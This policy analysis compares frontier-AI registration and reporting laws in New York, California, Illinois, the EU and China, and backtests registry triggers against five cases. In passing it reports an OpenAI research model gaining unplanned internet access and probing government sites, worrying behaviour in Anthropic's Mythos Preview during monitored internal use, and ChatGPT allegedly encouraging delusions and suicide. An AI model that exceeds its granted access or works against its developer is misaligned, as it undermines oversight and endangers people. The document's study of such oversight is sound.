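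A chatbot that encourages one person's delusions doesn't fit this definition. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) explains that New York deals with that harm in separate laws. One already requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts in users of companion chatbots. Another will restrict sycophantic or emotionally manipulative replies to children from June 2027. The state can therefore regulate a harm that the lists of malicious uses missed, but it did so after the harm had appeared.

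The new office is still small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September 2026, less than four months before the law takes effect. A research centre at the State University of New York in Binghamton, which has $55 million in donations and capital funding, will support the office and evaluate advanced AI systems independently. The attorney general has also created an enforcement unit, which was still hiring in November.

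### California and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before New York's RAISE Act. The law firm Alston & Bird says the New York law closely follows SB 53. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the frameworks and transparency reports that the two states require as identical, and says both states define catastrophic risk the same way.

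Unlike New York, California has no register of developers. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with New York's 72 hours, and it protects employees who report dangers. Since the start of 2026, large developers have also sent the state's emergency services office a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months, which could provide early warning.

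Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Chip Dispatch, its requirements are similar, but it adds independent audits of whether developers comply with safety rules. An auditor can catch a company that publishes a good framework and then ignores it, but a company could pass the audit without testing for a danger that its framework leaves out.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer may have to send confidential reports to more than one of these states, while officials in the other 47 see none of them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that New York share its reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. New York's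 Act lets DIGIT pass reports to other government bodies, so a warning sent to New York could reach the other states.

### The European Union and China

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of knowing that it will. Providers plan their computing power in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training ends, and possibly months before release. No other law described here requires providers to report a particular model this early.

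A provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. Providers of designated models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's DIGIT has no such power to intervene.

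The European duty to report incidents is less clear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the Commission's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about which incidents the law covers may be partly responsible. Developers and officials can disagree about a reporting duty even after an event has happened, and a duty to report a possible danger would be even harder to define.

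The Act has a separate register for AI systems it classifies as "high-risk" based on their use, such as in education or policing. McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a directory of contacts.

China has the largest register of the countries described here, with 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026). It has separate tracks for algorithms, where the focus is on their effects on behaviour and society, and for large models, where the focus is on their technical capabilities. A 2025 national safety standard is now in practice the benchmark for registering a large model. Hadfield reports that a 2024 draft of China's security standard required models to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard list "correctly".

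China's scheme therefore does more than collect information. But McKernon and colleagues say the register's main purpose is to manage AI's influence on public opinion and prevent social disruption. A model could pass a test designed for that purpose and still be very good at finding software flaws. The register also has thousands of entries, so officials may have trouble picking out the few models that could do serious damage. McKernon and colleagues set their thresholds high to avoid this problem.

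### Voluntary testing and federal proposals in the United States

The American government briefly had its own compulsory scheme. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They had to report planned training and the results of any "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order didn't say which tests to run. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

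The remaining checks are voluntary. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test major new models before and after release. The federal government kept testing voluntary in an executive order of 2 June 2026 and the framework that followed. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests some models before release. Developers can decline to sign a testing agreement, and the testers can't stop a release.

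In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's penalty for failing to register.

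Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. It would also let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Most of the laws are tied to a model's release, but this delay would apply to internal use. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules for their own benefit.

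### Which schemes ask for a forecast

Most of these duties concern what a developer has already built or knows. The transparency reports required by New York and California cover the model the company is releasing. McKernon and colleagues would ask developers to report tests they have already run and any important alternative uses they noticed during development. They thought it would be unreasonable, and perhaps impossible, to require a full account of everything a language model might be used for.

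Some rules are forward-looking, but they cover only a developer's plans. The EU's notification duty can apply once a provider knows that its model will cross the threshold. New York counts a company as a frontier developer once it has started training a model for which it "intends to use" enough computing power. In September 2024 the US Department of Commerce drafted a rule that would have required quarterly reports on activities planned for the next six months. A developer can supply this kind of information from its own budget, and officials who read it learn that a large model is coming but not what it will be able to do.

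The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, contains the clearest request for a forecast of capabilities. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory sorts its models into risk tiers, which it may define by the models' capabilities. It then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it must explain its assumptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

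Officials could score these estimates like any other dated forecast, provided each company's tiers are specific enough. If a company defined its next tier as a model that "significantly" helps an attacker, it could defend its forecast as easily as the British government could defend its own about "enhanced" memory.

New York might be able to ask for forecasts without a new law. The registration statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which seems to let DIGIT add questions. DIGIT could ask each company to predict its next model's score on a specific hacking test, with a range. But the statement is due only every two years, so DIGIT would do better to collect these predictions with the quarterly summaries.

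### Why officials want a register

The main argument for a register is that an authority can't inspect something it doesn't know exists. Hadfield, who argues that "you can't regulate what you can't see", contrasts AI with cars and medical devices. A regulator can buy a car, crash it and take it apart, and engineers outside the company understand the physics well enough to predict how it will behave. Frontier models are kept on company servers and protected as trade secrets, and outside researchers can't afford to build their own.

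Officials can also require registration without first deciding who is right about the danger. Hadfield points out that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton consider AI a threat to humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, thinks such fears are ridiculous. A minister who can't tell whom to believe still has reason to find out what companies are building. The information might help settle the disagreement, and the staff who handle it would gain expertise that governments now lack.

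This argument supports registering models much more than registering developers. Officials already know about OpenAI and Anthropic. New York's list gives them a responsible person to contact and a way to charge companies for supervision, but it is unlikely to reveal a previously unknown large laboratory.

### Secrecy, cost, evasion and the power to block

Developers worry about their trade secrets, and some of what they know could be dangerous if it leaked. McKernon and colleagues warn that a leaked training method could help someone less careful build a similar model. New York lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. It also exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests.

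This protection makes the information less useful to everyone else. Outside forecasters, whose predictions for the virology test were off by years, won't see the summaries that might have corrected them. DIGIT will publish anonymised incident totals each year, but the first report isn't due until 2028.

Registration takes little work, since large companies already have most of the information, but frequent updates take more. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reports would put constant pressure on developers without revealing much more than twice-yearly ones, but New York and California chose to ask for internal-use summaries every quarter. Quarterly reporting seems the better choice, since new models arrive every few weeks or months. The greater burden may fall on governments, which need people who can understand what they receive.

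Any fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. New York makes this harder by counting the computation used to modify a model as well as to train it originally. But it doesn't specify whether a developer who trains a small model on a larger model's answers must also count the computation used to train the larger model. A company with a powerful model and less than $500 million in revenue doesn't have to register, though it must still report incidents and publish a basic transparency report.

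*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A company can redesign a model to fit under a limit much more easily than it can shrink its whole business. But this approach might overlook a small company with an unexpectedly dangerous model. New York requires registration only from developers with both high revenue and a large model. A legislature more worried about missing a danger than about burdening companies could require it from developers that meet either test.

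Critics who fear the most dangerous models have a more basic complaint that most registers only collect information. The Act's listed penalties cover late or false paperwork and a company's failure to follow its own framework. They include no order to stop a release, even if DIGIT read in a quarterly summary that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The fines may not deter anyone either, since the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

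McKernon and colleagues left out licensing on purpose, partly because they expected companies to resist it. A power to keep models off the market would also delay products whenever a forecast of danger was mistaken. But early information helps only if someone can act on it, and officials may have just a few days to act when a model's parameters are about to become public. Hadfield's suspension power is a compromise that would work for closed models but not for open-weight ones. A company could release its model without permission, and the government could later withdraw it from business customers.

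## Which systems a registry would have flagged, judged by past cases

Most of these schemes are too new to have a record, but anyone can apply their triggers to systems that have already caused harm or surprised officials. The backtest below does this for five cases. Its verdicts are original reasoning from public facts, not published results, and another assessor could reasonably disagree with several of them.

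### Five cases and five triggers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, using GPT-3.5. Criminals soon had similar tools for writing fraudulent emails, and lawsuits now allege that ChatGPT itself encouraged delusions and suicide. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 gave anyone free access to a reasoning model close to the best commercial ones. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could find thousands of serious software flaws.

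The fourth case is a research model that was never released to the public. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after the research model gained unplanned internet access. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was OpenAI's second pause in three months, and the company expected to need more. The fifth case is the group of cheap open-weight models that attackers used in autumn 2026.

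People already know that these five mattered, so they are better at exposing a trigger's misses than its false alarms.

Suppose that a developer had to register a model if:

- the model could help with a danger on a published list, such as the lists of malicious uses
- training it took more than 10^26 operations (the American threshold) or 10^25 (the European one)
- the developer's revenue exceeded $500 million a year
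- the developer itself expected the model to have a dangerous ability
- the model reached a set mark on a dangerous-capability evaluation before staff began using it

The backtest applies each trigger separately and assumes that every developer would have complied. That assumption is generous to the registry, because DeepSeek is Chinese and a British or American registry would have had little power over it.

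### The computing power behind the five

Epoch AI lists 33 models, up to about mid-2025, that probably took more than the European threshold of 10^25 operations to train. GPT-4 is on the list, at 2.1 × 10^25, but GPT-3.5 is not. The threshold would therefore have covered ChatGPT only after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4 in March 2023.

DeepSeek published enough detail for outsiders to work out R1's figure with a standard approximation:

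Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters active for each token × tokens of training data

DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training V3 therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the first round of reinforcement learning added about 0.6 × 10^24, though the true figure could be half that, and a second round may have added a similar amount. The total is around 4 × 10^24, or 40% of the European threshold and 4% of the American one. R1 would also have fallen below the other size limits that McKernon and colleagues proposed, since its training data was about a seventh of their limit and its active parameters were 4% of theirs.

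The only public figure for Mythos Preview's training compute is a guess quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt put it at around 10^27 operations, ten times the American threshold of 10^26. OpenAI has given no figure for its research model, but a model of that kind probably passed the threshold too. The NCSC has not said which open models the attackers used.

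| Case | List of dangers | Training compute | Company size | Developer's forecast | Test before internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | At release, for phishing but not for harm to users | No | No | None known | Probably not |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | At release, for phishing | No | Probably not | None known | Probably, shortly before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes, for hacking, once somebody had tested it | Yes, during training | The company, not the model | Partly, during training | Partly, in February 2026 |
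| OpenAI's research model, September 2026 | Only after the incident | Probably, during training | The company, not the model | None known | Probably too late |
| Cheap open-weight models, autumn 2026 | At release, for hacking | Unknown | Some of the developers | None known | Probably |
| *Harmless models also caught* | Hundreds | About 30 | About 25, plus smaller models | One to three | Up to three |

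In the last row, "harmless" means that nobody has confirmed the model to be seriously dangerous. The ranges allow for doubtful cases such as Claude Opus 4, whose danger Anthropic could not rule out. Some of the other models may also have harmed people. For instance, several GPT-4 models on Epoch AI's list ran ChatGPT during part of the period the lawsuits cover.

### What each trigger would have missed

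A published list catches the most cases only because it catches nearly everything, since almost any capable text generator can help write a phishing email. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations by May 2025, and most of those would have had to register. The list would also have flagged ChatGPT for the wrong reason, because the entry would have led officials to prepare for fraud without warning them about lonely users.

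A registry based on training compute does well on the two largest models but badly on the two that spread fastest. It also produces a moderate number of false alarms. Of the 33 models above the European threshold, only o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could plausibly be called dangerous. A fixed threshold would soon fail to keep the register short, because the number of models above it is expected to grow quickly. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the American threshold by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

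More computing power doesn't always mean a more capable model. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less computing power in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did. Outsiders also can't easily check how much a developer used. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Besides the 33 models on its list, Epoch AI found 22 that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out.

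A registry limited to companies with at least $500 million in revenue would have missed OpenAI in 2022, when its revenue was far lower, and almost certainly DeepSeek in 2025. Twelve developers made the 33 models. If only Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu had too little revenue, the registry would have covered 27 of those models, along with many smaller ones from the other nine developers. It would have listed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, but officials already knew about both.

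A registry triggered by developers' own forecasts would have raised very few false alarms. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was one, and the 2025 biology warnings about Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent may have been two more. OpenAI's warning about Astra held up. *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, explains that the company had earlier judged that the model might reach the "critical" level for hacking, and that further tests convinced it that the model had. But in four of the five cases no public forecast exists, and in the fifth it was incomplete. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw early signs of very strong general abilities, which is less specific than predicting that the model would be exceptionally good at hacking. Relying on developers' forecasts would also give companies a reason not to look for such abilities.

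Testing before internal use seems the best of the five in theory, and Anthropic tried it with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company kept the first usable version out of its staff's coding tools for 24 hours, which it had never done before, while a team ran about a dozen checks on whether the model might act against the company's interests. The team found no sign of harmful goals, and staff began using the model on 24 February. The most worrying behaviour appeared only in later use, which Anthropic was monitoring. The company blames this partly on the short deadline and partly on the rarity of the behaviour, which testers could have seen only by running many long sessions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which limited internal use of one model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's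 tests had missed, so it suspended access.

A one-day test would have been even less likely to catch the alleged harm to ChatGPT users, which built up over weeks of conversation. It would probably have come too late for the OpenAI model that was still in research.

These verdicts also depend on what counts as a false alarm. Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and launched without causing a catastrophe, as Epoch AI reports. By that argument, flagging Mythos Preview would have been a false alarm. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview and launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software, and nobody can know what would have happened if it had done neither.

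### How scans for new medicines compare

Health services have tracked upcoming drugs for decades, mainly to know what they will have to pay for. Vogler (2022), in *Ready for the future?*, surveyed public authorities in 44 countries in 2019 and found that six, including Iceland, Italy and the Netherlands, had scanning systems for medicines. Drug scanners have much better information than officials who follow AI, because companies enter their trials in registers years before a drug goes on sale, and many also tell scanners in confidence what they plan to launch.

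Medicine also has a study that measured how well a scan worked, which AI lacks. In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) treated the predictions of Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre like diagnostic test results. Three to five years after each prediction, experts judged whether the technology had made a difference.

| Measure | What it means | Result | 95% confidence interval |
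|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (the same as recall) | Share of important technologies that the centre had flagged | 71% | 36–92% |
| Specificity | Share of unimportant technologies that it had passed over | 73% | 64–80% |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | Share of flagged technologies that proved important | 14% | 6–30% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of passed-over technologies that proved unimportant | 98% | 92–99% |

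A scan can flag most of the important technologies and still be wrong in six out of seven of its flags, because important technologies are rare. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 120 technologies, seven of them important, in which the centre would have flagged five of the seven and about 30 of the other 113. With only about seven important cases, the estimate of sensitivity could easily be off by 20 percentage points or more. The five AI cases can't be used to estimate a percentage, because there are so few of them and they were chosen for being well known.

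If one model in a hundred were dangerous, a registry trigger with the centre's sensitivity and specificity would flag about 40 models for every dangerous one it caught. Simpson and colleagues thought the centre's accuracy acceptable, and for a scan it probably is, since a false alarm only takes up some of an analyst's time. It would be much less acceptable for a registry whose officials delayed every model they flagged.

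Simpson and colleagues add two caveats that apply equally to AI. An early warning may itself reduce a technology's impact, since the system is meant to help control the technology's spread, and expert opinion is an imperfect standard for judging accuracy. Medical horizon-scanning programmes have nevertheless kept checking their work. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) set out to measure how accurately a Spanish programme had identified disruptive non-drug health technologies between 2016 and 2023. Such results are hard to compare because the field has no standard way to report how scanners find, select and rank technologies, as *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes.

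The comparison with drug registries fails mainly because a general-purpose model has no specific purpose. A company registers a drug trial for a particular disease, with a dose and a measure of success, so a horizon scanner can look up how many patients have the disease and estimate the cost of treating them. But Anthropic could truthfully have registered Mythos Preview as an assistant for coding, reasoning and research, and an official would have learned little about its ability to break into computers. Drugs do have unexpected side effects, and doctors prescribe them for conditions the manufacturer never mentioned, but nearly all these surprises concern the patient who takes the drug, whereas a model can surprise people in unrelated fields.

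Time is the other difference. Trials take years, while Mythos Preview went from its first internal use to its announcement in six weeks.

Chemicals may be a closer parallel. McKernon and colleagues describe the EU's REACH rules, which require a company to register any substance it makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year, whatever its use. Like a training compute threshold, this trigger is based on quantity. But the company must also supply toxicity data, and a larger tonnage usually means that more people come into contact with the chemical. Training compute indicates a model's dangers less reliably.

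### Scans should choose the tests

Horizon scans have identified most of the serious malicious uses of AI in advance, which suggests a modest role for them in a registry as a source of things to test for. They are a poor basis for a legal definition of danger, because a legislature that writes a list into the definition fixes it at whatever experts feared that year. An authority that uses the list to choose tests can replace a test without a new law.

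*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to implement California's law, describes two hypothetical risks that became real in the year after the law passed: models found and exploited unknown software flaws, and they got into databases without permission.

One objection is that companies need to know beforehand what will require them to register. Officials who can add tests at any time could also use them against a company they dislike. An authority can address most of these concerns by publishing each test and its pass mark several months ahead, with reasons, and by letting companies challenge them. It would have to keep some questions secret to prevent developers from training their models on them, so companies would never have complete certainty.

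Changing tests is also much easier than repealing a law, so a government that acted early would be less likely to entrench an ineffective policy, the risk Singer and colleagues warn about.

### Room for abilities on no list

Tests chosen from the 2018 to 2022 lists would probably have missed the problems that ChatGPT's critics now complain about. A registry could reduce the risk of such misses by asking two open-ended questions: what can the model do that surprised its developer, and what harms have users reported that fit none of the official categories?

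Developers have answers to the first question. In its account of Mythos Preview, Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first let staff use them. It published this voluntarily six weeks later. A registry with an open question could have received a shorter version in March.

Critics of open questions expect that a company's lawyers will want to admit as little as possible, or that a nervous company may bury one serious surprise among 50 trivial ones. Officials could limit each entry to the three largest surprises since the previous entry and ask for the evidence behind each. They could also promise not to treat an honest answer as an admission of fault, though a court might still want to see it. Some companies would still hold back, but it would be harder for them to say later that nobody had asked.

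### Registration before internal use

McKernon and colleagues set the registration deadline at public release. That rule might not have covered Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, and it certainly would not have covered OpenAI's research model. If registration had been required before internal use, officials would have known about Mythos Preview at least six weeks before the public did. The quarterly summaries that California requires might have given no advance notice, because the summary for January to March could have arrived after the announcement on 7 April.

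OpenAI now divides its safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two days after Condon's report on the September pause, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A deadline at that point would be earlier still, and it is the only one of the three that would have covered the research model in time.

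McKernon and colleagues' case for waiting until release to register models has weakened. They pointed out that some models never reach the public, but one such model caused the trouble in September 2026. A short first entry would largely meet their other objections, about unfinished models and the workload for officials. It could list only the planned computing power, the tests the developer intends to run, the date staff will start using the model and a contact person. The developer could complete the entry at release. With about 30 models above the American threshold by 2027, a small office could read every entry.

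Registering OpenAI's research model would not have kept it off the internet, but officials would have known that it existed and whom to ask about it in an emergency.

### Entries that change with the model

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 less than a month later. McKernon and colleagues would have developers review their entries twice a year, so even a registry that listed V3 might have recorded nothing about R1 until the summer. Their proposal would require a full entry sooner if a variant used 20% more computing power than the best earlier one. The first round of reinforcement learning on V3 added about 20%, but that estimate could be off by a factor of two, so it is unclear whether R1 would have needed a new entry.

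The alternative condition in the same proposal, a 20% higher score on a test of a dangerous ability, would have worked better if somebody had run the test. An update should therefore be due when a model's abilities change, with a fixed date only as a backstop. A register can track products closely, as the American database of medical devices does by identifying each device by name, model and version.

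Developers will object that they change their models constantly, and officials may not want hundreds of updates. Raising the compute threshold every year would limit the number of updates, but it could also exclude from the registry the cheap open models that attackers favoured in autumn 2026, which did not need to be near the frontier.

A registry could track open-weight models separately. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, officials can download and test it without the developer's help, wherever the developer is. By then they can't withdraw it, but they can warn defenders. A registry entry for a closed model could also serve as a rough early warning about open ones. In July 2026, open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by about four months. Four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview was early August, and the rise in AI-assisted attacks began in September.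 The timing may be a coincidence, because the NCSC said the attackers' tools offered typical attackers nothing new.

### Forecasts with dates and probabilities

OpenAI's judgement that Astra "might" reach the critical level for hacking was useful, and later tests supported it, but it was too vague to score for accuracy. A registry could ask for a probability instead, such as a 70% chance that the next model will pass a named hacking test by a given date. Officials would record the forecast and calculate its Brier score once they knew the outcome.

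Companies would have reasons to game their forecasts. One that wants to seem careful can overstate the danger, one that fears a lawsuit can understate it, and one that doesn't care can answer 50% every time. Scoring would eventually reveal all three, since the first two will be wrong in a consistent direction and the third will score exactly 0.25. Officials would have to keep individual forecasts confidential and attach no penalty to a high number, or companies would report low ones.

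A few forecasts a year would prove little, but if the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list each answered five questions a quarter, a registry would have 240 forecasts after a year. Many would succeed or fail together, because one advance can raise every company's scores, so they would provide less information than 240 independent forecasts. They could still be checked much sooner than the predictions of Britain's medical horizon scanners, which took three to five years to check. Officials should also submit forecasts and have them scored the same way, both to learn whether the developers know more than they do and because companies are unlikely to take the exercise seriously if the people running it are exempt.
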